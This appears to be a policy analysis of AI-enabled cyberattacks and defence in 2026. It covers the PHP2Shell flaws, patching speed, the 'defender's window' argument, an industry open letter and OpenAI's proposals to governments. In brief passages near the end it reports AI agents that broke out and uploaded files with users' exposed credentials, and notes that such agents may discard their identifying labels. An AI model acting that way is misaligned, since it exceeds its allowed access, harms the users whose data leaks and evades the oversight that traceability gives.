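Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, could have done far more harm. Security researchers found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models, and the project shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

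By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, October 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Five days is more than twice CrowdStrike's 48 hours. Fast patching and the temporary restrictions may have prevented mass attacks, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit on ordinary sites than on the decoys. Attackers may also have broken into some sites undetected.

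The PHP case shows that a serious flaw and capable AI don't always lead to disaster within days, but it isn't typical. After researchers disclosed another web flaw, React2Shell, CrowdStrike followed up more than 800 leads at over 80 victims in four days.

### How fast authors revise their guidance

OpenAI has mostly added new documents instead of revising old ones. Twenty weeks passed between its December 2025 statement and its April 2026 action plan, but from August to October it published new guidance every month. In May, Anthropic likewise followed its April checklist with a separate guide to scanning code.

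That is fast for security advice, but readers have to work out which parts of the older documents still apply. On 6 September, nearly three weeks after publication, Brockman's essay had no revision note. Its ninth step recommends applying for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue access, but doesn't mention the hardware security key that individual applicants had needed since 1 September.

Authors could avoid much of this by putting a review date and a list of changes on each document. They can also refer readers to sources that others keep up to date. Anthropic's advice to patch every flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities covers new flaws as CISA adds them, and the EPSS estimates change daily, so Anthropic doesn't have to rewrite its guidance to keep up with either.

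New test results can change advice quickly. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's results for the Zero Energy range. NCSC had reviewed the range's design, so it may have known the results in advance, but most developers also know what their own models can do before the public does.

AISI's experience in May suggests that reviews of guidance should not wait for a new model's release. The version of Mythos Preview that finished The Last Ones six times out of ten was an update of a model AISI had already tested. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A review every two or three months would catch such changes, and authors could hold it sooner if a test or an incident contradicted their assumptions.

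### How fast organisations carry it out

The record patching rates of autumn 2026 measure how many fixes software makers released, but not when customers installed them. OpenAI's code red had shown that a merged patch may not be running everywhere, and Cloudflare needs days to release even its most urgent patches.

The strongest evidence is indirect. If attackers in autumn 2026 were succeeding with familiar weaknesses, their victims had not followed advice that was years old, and revising it every month would not have helped them.

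Adoption figures and average patch times are easy to misread. OpenAI's 2,000 approvals for trusted access don't show that anyone used the models or fixed anything with them. If a company with 1,000 machines patches 950 of them in a day and the other 50 in a month, its median patch time is under a day, but an agent that scans all 1,000 will find the 50 that are still unpatched. Organisations should measure how long their slowest machines take to be patched.

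Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. One reason, seen in the simulated networks, is that a defending agent can disrupt its owner's operations by blocking legitimate traffic or breaking a service, so defenders have to test and approve changes that an attacker would simply try. An attacker whose agent crashes a server has usually lost only one of many targets.

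### Principles that have held and numbers that age

Meserole told Congress that new AI capabilities don't require new security practices, and the NCSC's evidence from the autumn supports this. The outdated parts of the guidance are mostly the numbers attached to those practices.

| Principle | Number or assumption | Why it is ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Patch internet-facing systems first | Within 24 hours of an exploit | The NCSC now asks for hours |
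| Fix internal flaws in order of risk | Within days | Attackers used a Linux flaw of this kind within a day |
| Plan for more reported flaws | Ten times as many | The Linux kernel project fixed over 1,000 in a month |
| Contain an attack before it spreads | About three hours | CrowdStrike saw a thief go from a hijacked account to stolen data in under five minutes |
| Learn what normal activity looks like | Last year's baseline | AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many of CrowdStrike's leads as manual activity does |
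| Use better models than attackers have | A lead of six to ten months | AISI now puts it at about four |
| Test defences against a capable agent | A test that today's agents fail | Zero Energy lasted for one round of tests |

The five-minute theft began with a fraudulent phone call and did not require an autonomous agent, so it was never safe to treat three hours as the minimum. Even a 15-minute response would have been too slow, and only limiting what the hijacked account could reach would have helped.

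Principles have lasted better than advice that sets specific numbers. Removing a service from the internet protects it from any model that can't find another way in, and a key that stays inside a device is as hard for GPT-6.2 Astra to copy as for a person. Advice to give each program only the access it needs has lasted for the same reason.

Zero Energy's builders followed many standard defensive practices, including a security review by experts, but the models AISI tested still got through. Attackers in the field were mostly using weaker tools, against organisations that had neglected basic security. When tools like GPT-6.2 Astra spread, even organisations with basic security in place will also need a person or an automated system watching the network. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test agents that start outside the network separately from agents that already have a foothold.

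### The argument for a defender's window

OpenAI's October blueprint for governments calls defenders' present advantage "meaningful but potentially temporary". The argument for acting during the defender's window has four premises:

1. The models best at cyber work are closed, and their developers can decide who uses them.
2. Attackers will have equally capable models within months.
3. Until then, defenders can use the better models to find and fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit.
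4. Fixing them now will leave attackers with much less to find later.

If all four are true, organisations should put this work ahead of almost everything else.

The first premise is mostly true, but some attackers get around the access controls. Criminals steal API keys, and the NCSC's finding about illegal resellers suggests that some buy access. Most defenders also lack the full lead, because they use the public versions, which refuse some security work.

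Open-weight models have moved closer to closed models in cyber performance. By July 2026, they matched closed models from about four months earlier, according to AISI measurements reported in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model eight months behind the leader can complete tasks about 31% as long as the leader can, compared with 55% for a model four months behind.

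AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, and notes that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. Meserole adds that rivals can shorten the gap by distillation, training a model on a stronger one's answers. The companies he represents have an interest in stopping distillation. The gap still existed in July, since Kimi K3 got only about halfway through The Last Ones on average.

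AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, they would match it around March 2027, but by then there will probably be a stronger closed model. The term "window" is therefore slightly misleading, because there may be no single date on which it closes. Defenders benefit from each lead only if they can repair their systems before open-weight models catch up.

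Four months is about 17 weeks. If it takes four weeks to turn a new capability into advice, and an organisation then follows the six-week schedule in OpenAI's playbook to set up its repair process, seven weeks remain for most of the repairs. The next time, the process already exists, so 13 weeks remain. Those extra six weeks are a better argument for starting now than any particular closing date.

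The third premise is the weakest part of the argument, because repair is slower than discovery. Small organisations have the most trouble. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* notes that hospitals, school districts and water utilities often can't run these models themselves, so OpenAI's plan relies on security companies to do it for them. A company that manages a hundred clinics' computers is also an attractive target, because its remote-access tools reach all of them.

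Meserole expects automation to make small, poorly defended targets worth attacking when they weren't before. The organisations with the fewest staff may therefore see the largest increase in attacks. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends open-source patches where one fix suits everyone, but says some flaws will need custom ones. A rural water company is unlikely to have anyone who can write or check a custom patch.

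The fourth premise requires defenders to remove nearly all the flaws that attackers would find. Suppose an attacker's agent could find ten usable flaws in a company's systems, and the company has a 90% chance of fixing each one first. The chance that at least one remains is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If the company has a 99% chance of fixing each flaw, that falls to about 10%. Most of the reduction in risk comes from raising the chance of fixing each flaw above 90%, so a company that can't do that needs barriers that limit what an intruder can reach through any one flaw.

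Brockman hopes that new flaws will stop appearing. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code, and he thinks AI's skill at mathematics could make formal verification practical. Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Given what AI has proved in 2026, it may well be able to do the mathematics this requires.

But a proof covers only what the description includes. The file feature that started the leak at Hugging Face worked as documented, and the agents uploaded their files with credentials that users had left in public. Verified software would have closed some of the July agents' routes, probably including the unknown flaws in the package store, but it would not have stopped them from using the file feature or the public credentials.

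None of these objections justifies waiting, because the weaknesses attackers exploited in autumn 2026 were already worth fixing and would be even if open-weight models stopped improving.

### The open letter of 27 August

The August letter asks every organisation to treat cyber defence as an incident that takes precedence over everything except critical business operations. It asks security companies to test their products continuously against the best AI, governments to fund essential services that can't afford to act, and AI developers to provide money, training and access to models. By September it had 156 signatories, according to OpenAI's playbook.

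*Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the letter's signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and announced no specific investments. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* adds that the letter doesn't specify which signatories will provide the support it calls for. Some signatories linked the appeal to products they already sold.

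A letter like this can still help a security chief who needs the board's attention. The letter also usefully proposes measuring progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. OpenAI and its co-signatories could have turned these measures into targets by giving each a starting figure and a date.

The other is that developers should make their agents' identities traceable. Hugging Face might then have known on 13 July whom to call, instead of a week later. An agent that breaks out may discard its identifying label, so the label would have to come from something the agent can't change, such as the gateway it uses to reach the internet.

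About a week after the letter, OpenAI separately committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its own cyber models for defenders with few resources, starting in the US. It aimed for them to use the access within six months. OpenAI specified an amount, a deadline and a list of intended recipients, none of which are in the letter. If 20,000 organisations shared the access equally, each would get $50,000 worth, but many would still have nobody to approve and install the fixes.

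### OpenAI's October proposals to governments

By October, OpenAI was asking for rules. Its blueprint combines security duties for developers, hosts, deployers and users with public investment in fixing decades-old problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Legal duties could bind organisations that ignored every voluntary checklist.

The duty on hosts could help stop attackers who use open-weight models. Many of them rent computing power, and a host can see unusual activity and cut off an account even when the model's developer can't. The duty wouldn't reach attackers who use their own machines or rent from a host in a country that doesn't enforce it.

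The duty on users is the hardest to get right. A large bank can meet it, but a new legal requirement that comes without money or staff would mostly add paperwork for a small clinic. Governments would have to scale the duty to an organisation's size or pay for the help requested in the August letter.

The blueprint also leaves out concrete proposals for pacing the development of the most capable models, which would most directly give defenders more time. OpenAI wants developers and governments to do this so that safety can keep up, but on 21 October it said only that its proposals would come "soon".

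OpenAI argues that governments should agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities change. This approach suits AI attacks because legislation usually changes more slowly than attack tools or voluntary guidance. A law passed in April with a 24-hour patch deadline would have needed amending by December. Legislators would do better to require organisations to fix exploited flaws promptly and let an agency such as CISA set and revise the deadline.
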